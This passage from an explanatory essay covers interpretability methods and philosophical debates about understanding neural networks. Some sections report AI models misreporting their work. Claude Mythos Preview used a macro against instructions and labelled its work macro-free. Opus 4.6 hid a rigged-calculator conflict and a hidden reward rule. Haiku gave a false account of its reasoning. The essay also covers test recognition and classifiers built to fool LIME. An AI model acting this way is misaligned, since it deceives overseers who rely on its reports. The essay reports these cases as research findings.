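They also point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a direction, and for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. Distinguishing them separates the question of what a model represents from that of where and how it does so.

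Establishing what a model's activations represent is also harder than it may seem. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell showed that they could use a language model's activations to tell whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that such methods failed to generalise to some new statements, and that information inside a model isn't a belief unless the model uses it in the right way. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and changed the activations to see whether the outputs changed accordingly.

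Williams and colleagues offer this exchange as evidence that philosophy can improve experiments. To the objection that interpretability researchers could do the philosophy themselves, they grant that scientists can contribute, but argue that doing it well takes training and that philosophers with technical knowledge can save scientists from reinventing old ideas. Their examples support a modest version of the claim. In the case of belief, philosophers mainly contributed a stricter standard and a criticism of existing tests, while machine learning researchers ran experiments to try to meet the standard and address the criticism.

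### Does understanding depend on who is asking?

Lipton warned against treating interpretability as just a matter of what satisfies people, even if a patient and an engineer need different explanations. A developer who optimises explanations to please users may end up with ones that are plausible but false. People already give such explanations. Lipton mentions reports that universities attributed admissions decisions to qualities like leadership when the real reason was often racial or gender discrimination.

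The feeling of understanding is also unreliable. Beisbart and Räz cite the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argues that hindsight and overconfidence strongly influence this feeling. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people affected by algorithmic decisions want to know, discusses a related bias called the illusion of explanatory depth, which leads people to overestimate how well they understand something. Bolukbasi and colleagues' participants may have had a similar illusion when they saw patterns in the sentences for randomly chosen directions in BERT.

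Beisbart and Räz answer that people care about different questions, but whether someone has properly addressed a given question is a matter of fact. The patient may care about simplicity and the engineer about accuracy, but whether the border of the mole affected the label doesn't depend on what either of them cares about.

The answer works well for questions that are already precise, but many are not. For example, someone might ask which smallest change to a photograph would have produced a different label. Suppose one candidate changes 100 pixels by 1 unit of brightness each, and another changes a single pixel by 20 units. The first change is smaller by the usual geometric measure (the square root of the summed squares), at 10 versus 20, but the second is smaller if we count the pixels changed. Each measure gives a correct answer, but the network doesn't determine which measure the patient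 should care about.

Whether an explanation is simple enough also depends on the person who receives it, but it can still be tested. For example, one can ask the patient to predict the network's output for a slightly different mole, then compare her prediction with the actual output. The result may not match her own sense of how well she understands.

Räz takes a similar middle position. He accepts that context may settle what a question means and how much detail an answer needs, but not which facts are relevant. He adds that in science, a community of experts decides whether people can grasp an explanation. This makes the judgment less dependent on individuals, though the community can be divided or wrong.

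Explaining a network to a layperson remains difficult even if experts understand it. Räz points out that a sketch of the full explanation may mislead her if nobody tells her what it leaves out, but that telling her everything it leaves out would overwhelm her, as the full explanation would. He suggests having an expert guide her through the differences that matter for her purposes. This could work for a patient with a worrying diagnosis, but as Räz acknowledges, it takes far more resources than giving everyone the same sketch.

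## Can a simplified, partly false explanation give understanding?

The engineer's two explanations of the mole network, one too long to use and the other possibly wrong, illustrate a general dilemma that Beisbart and Räz describe. People can often understand a deep network only through simplifications, which tend to include idealisations, deliberate falsehoods that serve a purpose. An explanation of such a network is therefore either too complicated or false, and it is puzzling how a false one could help anyone.

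Scientists often use assumptions they know are false. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. It treats the molecules as if they took up no space and never attracted each other. No such molecules exist, but the law still helps to explain why a balloon swells as it rises into thinner air.

### Must every explanation be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes, "Explanations must be wrong." She argues that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model, so people wouldn't need the original model. She concludes that important decisions call for simple models from the start.

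She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the first one's behaviour. The argument mostly works for explanations of this kind. If a short list of rules gave the same label as the mole network for every photograph, the hospital wouldn't need the network. So if no simpler model can replace the network, any simpler model will get some photographs wrong.

Some explanations are not stand-ins for the network, and may be entirely true even though they leave out almost everything about it. One example is "With a smoother border, this mole would have been labelled 'probably harmless'", which anyone can check by editing the photograph and running the network again. Leaving something out is different from asserting something false. A street map without trees doesn't imply that the streets have none, whereas the London Underground map shows straight lines where the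 tunnels bend. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) uses the Underground map as an example of idealisation.

So Rudin's conclusion doesn't follow for explanations in general. We can make short, true statements about single predictions. It is much harder to make one that covers how a large network works across many inputs, so people use approximations for that.

### A straight line near one mole

Suppose a model gives each mole a risk score by multiplying two measurements between 0 and 1, the irregularity of its border, *b*, and its darkness, *d*:

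$$f(b,d) = b \times d$$

A mole with *b* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.5 scores 0.30. If *b* rises by 0.1, the score rises by 0.05, and if *d* rises by 0.1, it rises by 0.06. A local linear approximation turns these two slopes into a formula:

$$g(b,d) = 0.5b + 0.6d - 0.3$$

| Border *b* | Darkness *d* | Model's score | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
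| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The formula is almost right for similar moles. It is badly wrong for a very dark mole with a perfectly regular border, because it adds the effects of colour and border, while the model multiplies them.

Watson compares such approximations to drawing a tangent to a curve. One of the best-known methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), finds the slopes without looking inside the model. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes roughly these steps:

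1. Alter the input many times, for example by greying out patches of a photograph or changing the salary on a loan application.
2. Run the original model on each altered input.
3. Fit a linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the inputs that are closest to the original.
4. Report which features have the largest weights in the formula.

A simplified explanation can expose serious mistakes. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME in 2016, applied it to a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. They found that the classifier relied on the snow in the background.

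But altered inputs may be unlike anything the model would meet in use, because LIME and a similar method called SHAP assume that features vary independently of each other. Watson gives an example from a related technique that shuffles one feature at a time. A medical model that takes both sex and pregnancy as inputs has to make predictions for pregnant men. In 2020 Dylan Slack and other researchers exploited this weakness. They built classifiers that used one feature for real people but relied on other features for altered inputs, so LIME and SHAP failed to detect the feature that mattered most.

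### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

The simplest saliency maps apply the same idea to images, with one slope for each pixel. The slopes show which pixels the score is sensitive to, but not how the network uses them. Rudin reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog, and the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". She adds that researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is.

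In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A scrambled network can't recognise anything, so a map that explained its predictions should have changed a great deal. Maps of the plain slopes did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the upper layers, and still showed a crisp outline of the object. A program that only traces the edges in a photograph can produce a similar picture. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), critics cite this result as support for their view that such explanations only reassure people.

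In 2021 Nishanth Arun and colleagues tried eight kinds of saliency map on medical images, and each failed at least one of their tests. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues criticised the scrambling test. A map of random noise passes it easily, and a good map may change only partly, because the lower layers keep sending strong signals from the same parts of the image until the researchers scramble them too. Passing the test therefore shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it shows the right reasons.

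### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

A simplified model can also match another model's outputs without calculating them the same way. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the risk scores that COMPAS gives defendants. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only factors like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. In that case, the explanation "the score is high because the defendant is black" might predict the scores well but be wrong about how COMPAS calculates them.

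Even a close match can miss what is most interesting about a model. Suppose border and darkness vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. The best linear formula then accounts for 86% of the variance in *b* × *d*. The other 14% comes from the interaction between the two measurements, which the model captures and a linear formula can't. *Faithful to What?* reports the same problem in experiments on artificial and real data, where linear stand-ins closely matched a network's predictions but did not reproduce its gains in accuracy over simpler models.

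### The price of a shorter explanation

Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave things out, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. He treats the choice of a stand-in *g* for a network *f* as a minimisation problem, which one can write as

$$\min_g \; D(f,g) + \lambda\, S(g)$$

Here *D* measures how much the stand-in's outputs differ from the network's, *S* is the stand-in's size, and λ sets the penalty for each extra part. The loss for a sparse autoencoder has the same form, with one penalty for errors and another for activity.

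Suppose an engineer has three decision trees that imitate the mole network. If *D* is the share of photographs that get a different label and *S* is the number of leaves, the totals are:

| Leaves | Labels that differ | Total with λ = 0.01 | Total with λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 0.16 | 0.124 |
| 40 | 5% | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10.01 | 1.01 |

The tree with four leaves scores better under the higher penalty for complexity, and the tree with 40 scores better under the lower one. The choice of penalty depends on how much the reader can take in and how serious a mistake would be, which the mathematics doesn't determine. If *D* compares only labels, a tree that matches them for the wrong reasons can still score best.

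Søgaard's formula has two terms, but *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) describes a three-way trade-off between an explanation's simplicity, its accuracy and the range of inputs it covers. The formula for the mole is both short and accurate because it covers so few moles.

### Do falsehoods belong to understanding?

A doctor might learn the formula 0.5*b* + 0.6*d* − 0.3 and use it for moles similar to the original one. Philosophers disagree about whether she would understand the model's scores, and about what the false formula would contribute.

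Catherine Elgin holds that simplified models can provide understanding even though they are false. On her view, the formula could be part of what the doctor understands. Insa Lawler replies that falsehoods only help people reach an understanding whose content is true. Here, that content might be that, among moles like this one, the darker and more irregular ones score higher. Jonathan Kvanvig adds that the doctor needn't believe the formula at all, since she can use it while knowing where it goes wrong. For Kareem Khalifa, understanding is roughly knowing an explanation, or coming close to that. If explanations have to be true, the doctor is missing something important until she learns that the model multiplies.

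Beisbart and Räz suggest resolving the dilemma by requiring truth for explanation but not for understanding. Many accounts of explanation already require truth. A deductive-nomological explanation, for example, must have true premises. People might then lack an explanation of how a deep network works, perhaps forever, and still get a moderate understanding of it from simplified models.

One drawback of this proposal is that a hospital that gave a patient the output of LIME would have to admit that it hadn't explained her label. Khalifa can't accept the proposal, because it separates understanding from knowing an explanation. Beisbart and Räz say that someone with his view has to treat the two alike, either by dropping the requirement of truth for both or by arguing that idealised models can satisfy it for both. Lawler would presumably object too, though she could recommend the same simplified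 models as aids to understanding.

The proposal also fits poorly with Hills's list of abilities. The doctor can predict the scores of similar moles, but if asked for the reason behind a score, she might wrongly say that the model adds two effects. The proposal therefore seems better suited to understanding a model as a whole, where a few falsehoods may do little harm, than to understanding why it gave a particular score. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also thinks approximations are the best route to understanding a model as a whole, but he is willing to relax the requirement that explanations be true as well.

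### Explanation methods as scientific models

Some critics say that methods like LIME produce only "ersatz understanding", because the linear formula works differently from the network and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher accepts both points but denies that they rule out real understanding, since the ideal gas law has the same two faults. He lists three benefits of idealisation, which he also treats as evidence that a falsehood is useful:

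- **It simplifies.** A person can follow a linear formula but not a deep network.
- **It flags what makes no difference.** The gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, and LIME greys out the unimportant parts of a photograph.
- **It brings out one pattern by removing others.** Biologists explain why vampire bats feed unsuccessful hunters with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are wildly false, but they make it easier to see how sharing pays off in the long run. LIME ignores large changes to an input, and someone who was refused a loan may care more about small ones.

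He admits that none of this proves a particular explanation right, and that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features matter most. But he claims that critics have no general reason to dismiss such methods.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare the methods to scientific models, but the comparison makes them more worried. Engineers can safely use Newton's physics because they know where it fails. A patient given a chart of important features doesn't know which other moles it applies to. They illustrate the problem with a person who believes that an insect with six legs and four wings is a bee. If she hears that it has three wings, she will probably assume it lost one, but if she hears that it has two, she may decide it is a fly. No single weight for "number of wings" describes both reactions.

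The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that approximations can explain something to people who know their limits, and using a falsehood without believing it, as Kvanvig describes, requires the same knowledge. The mole formula could help a doctor who knows that it holds only for moles similar to the original one. A patient who hears only that "darkness counts for more than the border" might panic about a dark, perfectly regular mole that the model scores at zero.

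Zerilli defends even less realistic explanations when the aim is to judge whether a decision was justified. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that people can predict a chess program's moves by treating it as an agent that wants to win, without having to find a desire inside it. But Zerilli still requires such an explanation to track the system's behaviour.

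### Telling a useful idealisation from a misleading story

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. Both contain false assumptions. The gas law ignores the attraction between molecules, but at low pressure and high temperature this attraction hardly affects the result, and physicists can confirm this by adding correction terms and finding that they are tiny. The nitrogen model, to save computing power, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This distance matters a great deal for working out who caused the pollution, so the model attributed too much of it to farms. The modellers later removed the assumption.

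An idealisation should distort only what makes no difference to the question being asked. Sullivan turns this into two possible tests for explanations of a network. The "map" test requires a simpler stand-in model to give the same output as the network for every input. LIME and SHAP fail this test, and even the best method in one comparison reached only about 85% agreement. The "elimination" test requires the network's decision to stay the same when the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant are removed. A stand-in that relied on race to imitate COMPAS might do well on the first test and still fail the second.

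Whether a simplified explanation is good enough also depends on its purpose. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had paid off a debt. This could be true and useful advice even if her race had mattered more to the model, but as an account of why the bank refused her, it would leave out the main reason. Sullivan therefore wants users to know whether they are getting advice or an account of the decision.

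These tests examine the explanation. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, think of understanding in terms of abilities, as Hills does, which suggests testing the people who receive the explanation too. For the mole model, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. The engineers state which moles the explanation covers.
2. Doctors use it to predict the scores of new moles, including some near the limits of that range.
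3. They predict what will happen when someone smooths the border, darkens the mole or changes the background, and the engineers run the model to check.
4. The engineers apply the explanation method to a scrambled copy of the model, to make sure that it doesn't produce the same explanation.

The same checks would suit the simplified replacement models that researchers build for language models, but passing them is strong evidence only if they are hard to pass. Watson argues that a claim gains support by passing a test it would probably have failed if it were false, and complains that most explanation methods lack even an estimated error rate.

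Predicting new cases can be too easy a test of understanding. If most dark moles also have irregular borders, a doctor who believes that only darkness matters will predict the model's scores for ordinary photographs quite well. Her mistake will show when an engineer edits a photograph to darken a pale mole with a perfectly regular border. She will expect a higher score, but the model will still return zero.

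## How much of a large model can researchers now explain?

In March 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models at the time, arrived at particular answers. The team replaced parts of the model with simplified versions that were easier to read, studied the result, and then checked their conclusions on Haiku itself. This method, called circuit tracing, has produced some of the most detailed explanations of a large model's answers, and the cases where it fails give a rough measure of how much remains unexplained.

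### Tracing a single answer

Haiku is a transformer. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons then processes each token separately. These neurons are typically polysemantic, so a diagram of how they affect one another would be very hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this in six steps:

1. Train a second network to do the neurons' work using features that people can describe. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, it predicts what the neurons in that layer and later ones will output. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features.
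2. Run the model on one prompt and correct the replacement wherever it differs from the original. These corrections enter the explanation as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Copy the attention patterns from the original too. For this prompt, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the model.
3. Draw a graph with a node for every active feature, input token, error and likely output, and an arrow wherever one node directly affects another.
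4. Remove the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.
5. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand.
6. Suppress or boost some of the features in the original model, and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The strength of an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is the activation of *s* times the weight between them:

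$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

If *s* has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.5, the arrow has a strength of 1. If the only other arrow into *t* has a strength of −0.6, then *t* receives 0.4 in total. The effects can be added like this only because step 2 holds attention fixed and the replacement's features bypass the neurons' nonlinear step.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Haiku might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which promoted "Austin" together with features for "capital", but a direct arrow also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed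 the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this experiment as the best available standard for an explanation. Haiku, not the replacement model, produced the answer "Sacramento", so a wrong explanation would probably have failed the test. But they add that the features still belong to the replacement model.

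### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two main groups of features working side by side, rather than adding column by column and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. In the group that estimates the size of the answer, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the group that handles the last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Haiku answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

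The researchers then suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36. Haiku confidently answered 98, with the right first digit and the last digit it would get from adding 9 to 9. When they instead suppressed the features for the final 9 in 59, the answer should have been 92 by the same reasoning, because 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. So the graph correctly showed that the two groups work separately, but it didn't predict every digit.

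It may seem odd that Haiku needs features for particular pairs of digits, when it could have a single feature for "the sum is 5". One step isn't enough for that, for much the same reason that a plain weighted sum couldn't control the staircase lamp. A feature adds up a contribution from the first number, *p*, and one from the second, *q*, and becomes active if the total is high enough. But whatever the contributions are,

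$$(p_1 + q_4) + (p_2 + q_3) = (p_1 + q_3) + (p_2 + q_4)$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both totals on the left are above the threshold. At least one of the totals on the right must also be above it, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Haiku avoids this problem by detecting pairs first and combining them afterwards.

The same feature for 6 and 9 was active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, it helped Haiku predict the year of publication, 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

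Addition is an unusually easy case, because the researchers could test every feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When they had only examples of ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as taking a feature for "6 plus 9" to be one for "ends in 5" because a 5 usually came next. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be much worse for features connected with, for example, refusing a request, where there is no table of right answers to check against.

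### Prompts that tracing doesn't explain

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own impression, and the prompts weren't a representative sample. They also stress that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Error nodes account for part of what remains unexplained. In the largest replacement for Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. For a smaller, 18-layer test model, it was 11.5%. Uncorrected errors build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the test model's replacement on its own, its most likely next token matched the original's in only half of the cases, though they had left out the easiest tokens to predict. When Haiku refused one request with garbled spelling, almost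 all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

A bigger gap is that the graphs don't explain how attention selects the earlier tokens the model draws on, and sometimes that selection is exactly what needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. According to the graph, Haiku answered B because of a feature for text that follows "(B)". This is useless as an explanation because it leaves out how Haiku picked 1945. Further experiments found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, but the researchers could only guess how attention used them.

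An explanation may also depend on inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for famous people suppress them, and Haiku names his sport. They stay active if the question is about an unknown "Michael Batkin", and Haiku does not give an answer. A full explanation of the Jordan answer therefore has to include the suppressed features, but the graphs normally leave out inactive features, and there are tens of millions to search through.

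In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) raise the more general problem that every such method throws away detail. Pruning a graph may do no harm on the prompts that researchers try, but a discarded part could still matter on a rare input. Greenspan and colleagues want guarantees about how much influence the discarded detail could have. Their work is still a research plan, and they hope to adapt techniques that physicists use to show when small-scale details make no difference at a larger scale.

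When Anthropic published these studies, it wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". The field was still far from complete explanations in November 2026. Barez and colleagues list incompleteness and the difficulty of scaling up among the field's open problems, and say it isn't clear whether current methods can deal with the failures that matter most for safety. They describe six research programmes, only one of which aims at a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms. In another, "pragmatic interpretability", researchers look for whatever insight helps with a particular safety task.

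### Reading the steps in between

Tracing a model's computation takes a lot of work for each prompt. Some newer methods try only to read what the model has computed by a certain point, without reconstructing the steps that produced it.

At every token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to the list at an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer on the spot. The results are often unreadable in early layers, which use the numbers differently. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is meant to correct for this. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

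$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Here *h*ℓ is the list at that layer and *h*final is the list after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in *h*ℓ would alter *h*final, and the researchers average it over a thousand texts. Multiplying *h*ℓ by *J*ℓ before applying the table gives a ranking of the words that these activations tend to make the model output, immediately or later.

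For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21, then 42, then 49 highest in successive layers.

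But a model can use information that doesn't appear in the lens, and it can do a task without using the information that does. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage while breaking its lines at roughly the right width, which requires keeping track of how long they are. Yet numbers appeared in the lens only when someone asked for the length, not while the model was writing the lines. In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations for a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The part of the activations that the lens can describe typically accounts for less than 10% of their variance.

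The lens also covers only single-token concepts, though the researchers have tried extensions. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that the lens finds the variables in a computation but reveals little about the algorithm that computes them. In the example of the web-spinning animal, the lens finds "spider" but doesn't show how the model got from webs to spiders. Another LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the new lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are much older and smaller than Sonnet 4.5, so the result doesn't undermine the experiments on Claude, but the method evidently doesn't suit every language model.

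### Turning activations into sentences

Other researchers train language models to describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which replace some of the words in its prompt. Its training tasks include identifying the words that came before or after the activations, and answering questions about the instructions the other model had received. Researchers can train it this way only on questions whose answers they already know.

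Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without known answers. They use two copies of the model they want to study. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the second, which sees only the text, tries to reconstruct the activation. As Anthropic explains in *Natural language autoencoders*, a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The score is

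$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared distance from the mean activation}}$$

The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. They had started at 0.3 to 0.4, after the researchers taught them to summarise the text that the model had just read. A fair part of the score could therefore come from describing the visible text rather than anything hidden in the model.

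The descriptions nonetheless helped Anthropic find the causes of odd behaviour before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

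In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a circuit-tracing graph supported this. During a similar audit, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a shortcut in code) against its instructions and labelled its work as free of macros. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output.

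The descriptions often contain falsehoods, though. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. The rate of false statements did not fall during training. People can't check a claim about what a model intended by reading the text, as they can with a claim about the text itself.

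Šekrst and Geld argue that the score measures the wrong thing. A description may contain enough information to recover an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a number plate identifies a car without describing its engine. They raise the same objection to the researchers' evidence that the method can detect when a model has recognised a test. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned testing more often during tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference. But a state that responded only to artificial wording would change in the same way, so the experiments don't show that the model believed it was in a test.

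### Explanations by AI agents

Describing features and following graphs takes more time than researchers have, so they increasingly use AI for parts of the work. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had a language model label the neurons of GPT-2, and scored each label by how well it predicted when the neuron would be active. They acknowledged that a label can score well by describing something that often occurs alongside what the neuron responds to. Two years later, Ameisen and colleagues still found human labels more reliable than automated ones, and no automatic method could group the features well enough for their graphs.

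By 2026 AI agents were carrying out whole investigations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a model that its developers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and asked them to find the root cause. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations did better than agents with other tools, and some succeeded without seeing the data that had caused the problem. This is a fairly strong test because there was a right answer that the agents didn't know. It shows that the descriptions can help an investigator even though many of their details are false. In ordinary use nobody knows the right answer beforehand, and an agent that reads a false description may base a convincing but wrong explanation on it.

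### Asking the model

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing its features, but its explanation can be wrong. After Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had done so. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, so that description was wrong. The researchers' explanation is that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating the many explanations of carrying the 1 in its training text, while training separately shaped the features that do the adding.

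Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can mislead readers, just as an explanation given afterwards can. Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case in which Haiku started from a target answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it. A reader would have thought that the written steps had produced the answer. Naseem (2026) likewise concludes in a survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, that models' explanations can be superficial or misleading.

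To measure how often a model mentions what influenced it, researchers can add a possible influence to the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the response refers to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Opus 4.6:

| | Without the reward rule | With the reward rule |
|---|---|---|
| Request | a random odd number | a random odd number |
| Hidden instructions | none | a line of code that rewards even numbers |
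| Answer | always odd | almost always even |
| Mentions of the reward | – | none |

The comparison shows that the rule affected the answer, but the model's responses did not mention this. The result comes from a single artificial prompt, and the researchers note that the behaviour was brittle. The request was also just for a number, so leaving out the reason is less misleading than Haiku's false account of its addition. But anyone who read only the responses would not have learned why the numbers were even.

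### Reports that depend on internal states

Models' reports about themselves can be wrong, but there is evidence that language models can sometimes introspect on their internal states. Anthropic's interpretability team announced this evidence in October 2025 on its site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The researchers who developed the Jacobian lens have since tested this ability in more detail.

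Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer", and the model then answered "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". In another experiment, they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model read the question, it usually reported lightning, and the word didn't appear anywhere else in the reply.

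These directions are chosen because they make the model more likely to say a word, so some effect on its reports was expected. To see whether other directions would work equally well, the researchers split the model's full representation of each concept into the part that the lens can describe and the rest. The first part made up only 6–7% of the variance. But when they swapped two concepts using this part alone, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the rest. So the model's reports depend mostly on a small part of its activations.

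This may help to explain Haiku's mistake. A model might be able to report that it reached 21 on the way to 49 without having access to the features that added 4 and 17. Its reports also aren't reliable evidence that anything unusual has happened. When the researchers planted nothing and began Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model's most likely next word was "elephant".

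### Which kinds of opacity have given way

Researchers have made the most progress on the problem of units that have no obvious meaning. They can now find directions with a recognisable meaning in commercial models, and change a model's answer in a predictable way by changing one of them. Some of these directions may be products of the method used to find them.

Researchers have made less progress on the difficulty caused by a model's size. Pruning makes the graph for one answer manageable, although it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Each graph also explains only one prompt, which isn't enough to remove inference-opacity. Ameisen and colleagues tried to describe the connections between features for all prompts at once. This worked for addition, where they could consider only the features that are active on sums. Elsewhere, the connections were mostly hard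 to understand, because millions of features have some weight between them even if they are never active together.

Researchers still cannot explain most interactions through attention, as the question about the war shows. Anthropic has released natural language autoencoders for several open models, and anyone can try the Jacobian lens on them. Outsiders still cannot repeat the studies of Claude, however, because Anthropic keeps the model's internals secret.

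Researchers know least about how training produces the mechanisms they find. They traced Opus 4.6's sudden use of Russian to faulty training examples, but that was a single flaw that a person could recognise immediately. They have no comparable account of how Haiku developed a feature for adding 6 and 9, or why it learned to add using two rough methods in parallel when its training text explains how to carry the one.

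## Is the opacity unavoidable?

Methods for explaining large models are improving, but there are three arguments that some opacity will remain. Good explanations may take too much computation to find, a network may fit many conflicting explanations equally well, and models that people can understand may be less capable. (Stein and Raidl's suggestion that some opacity about training is irreducible would be a fourth.) Parts of these arguments are mathematical proofs, while other parts rest on measurements or conjecture.

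### The smallest set of features that settles the answer

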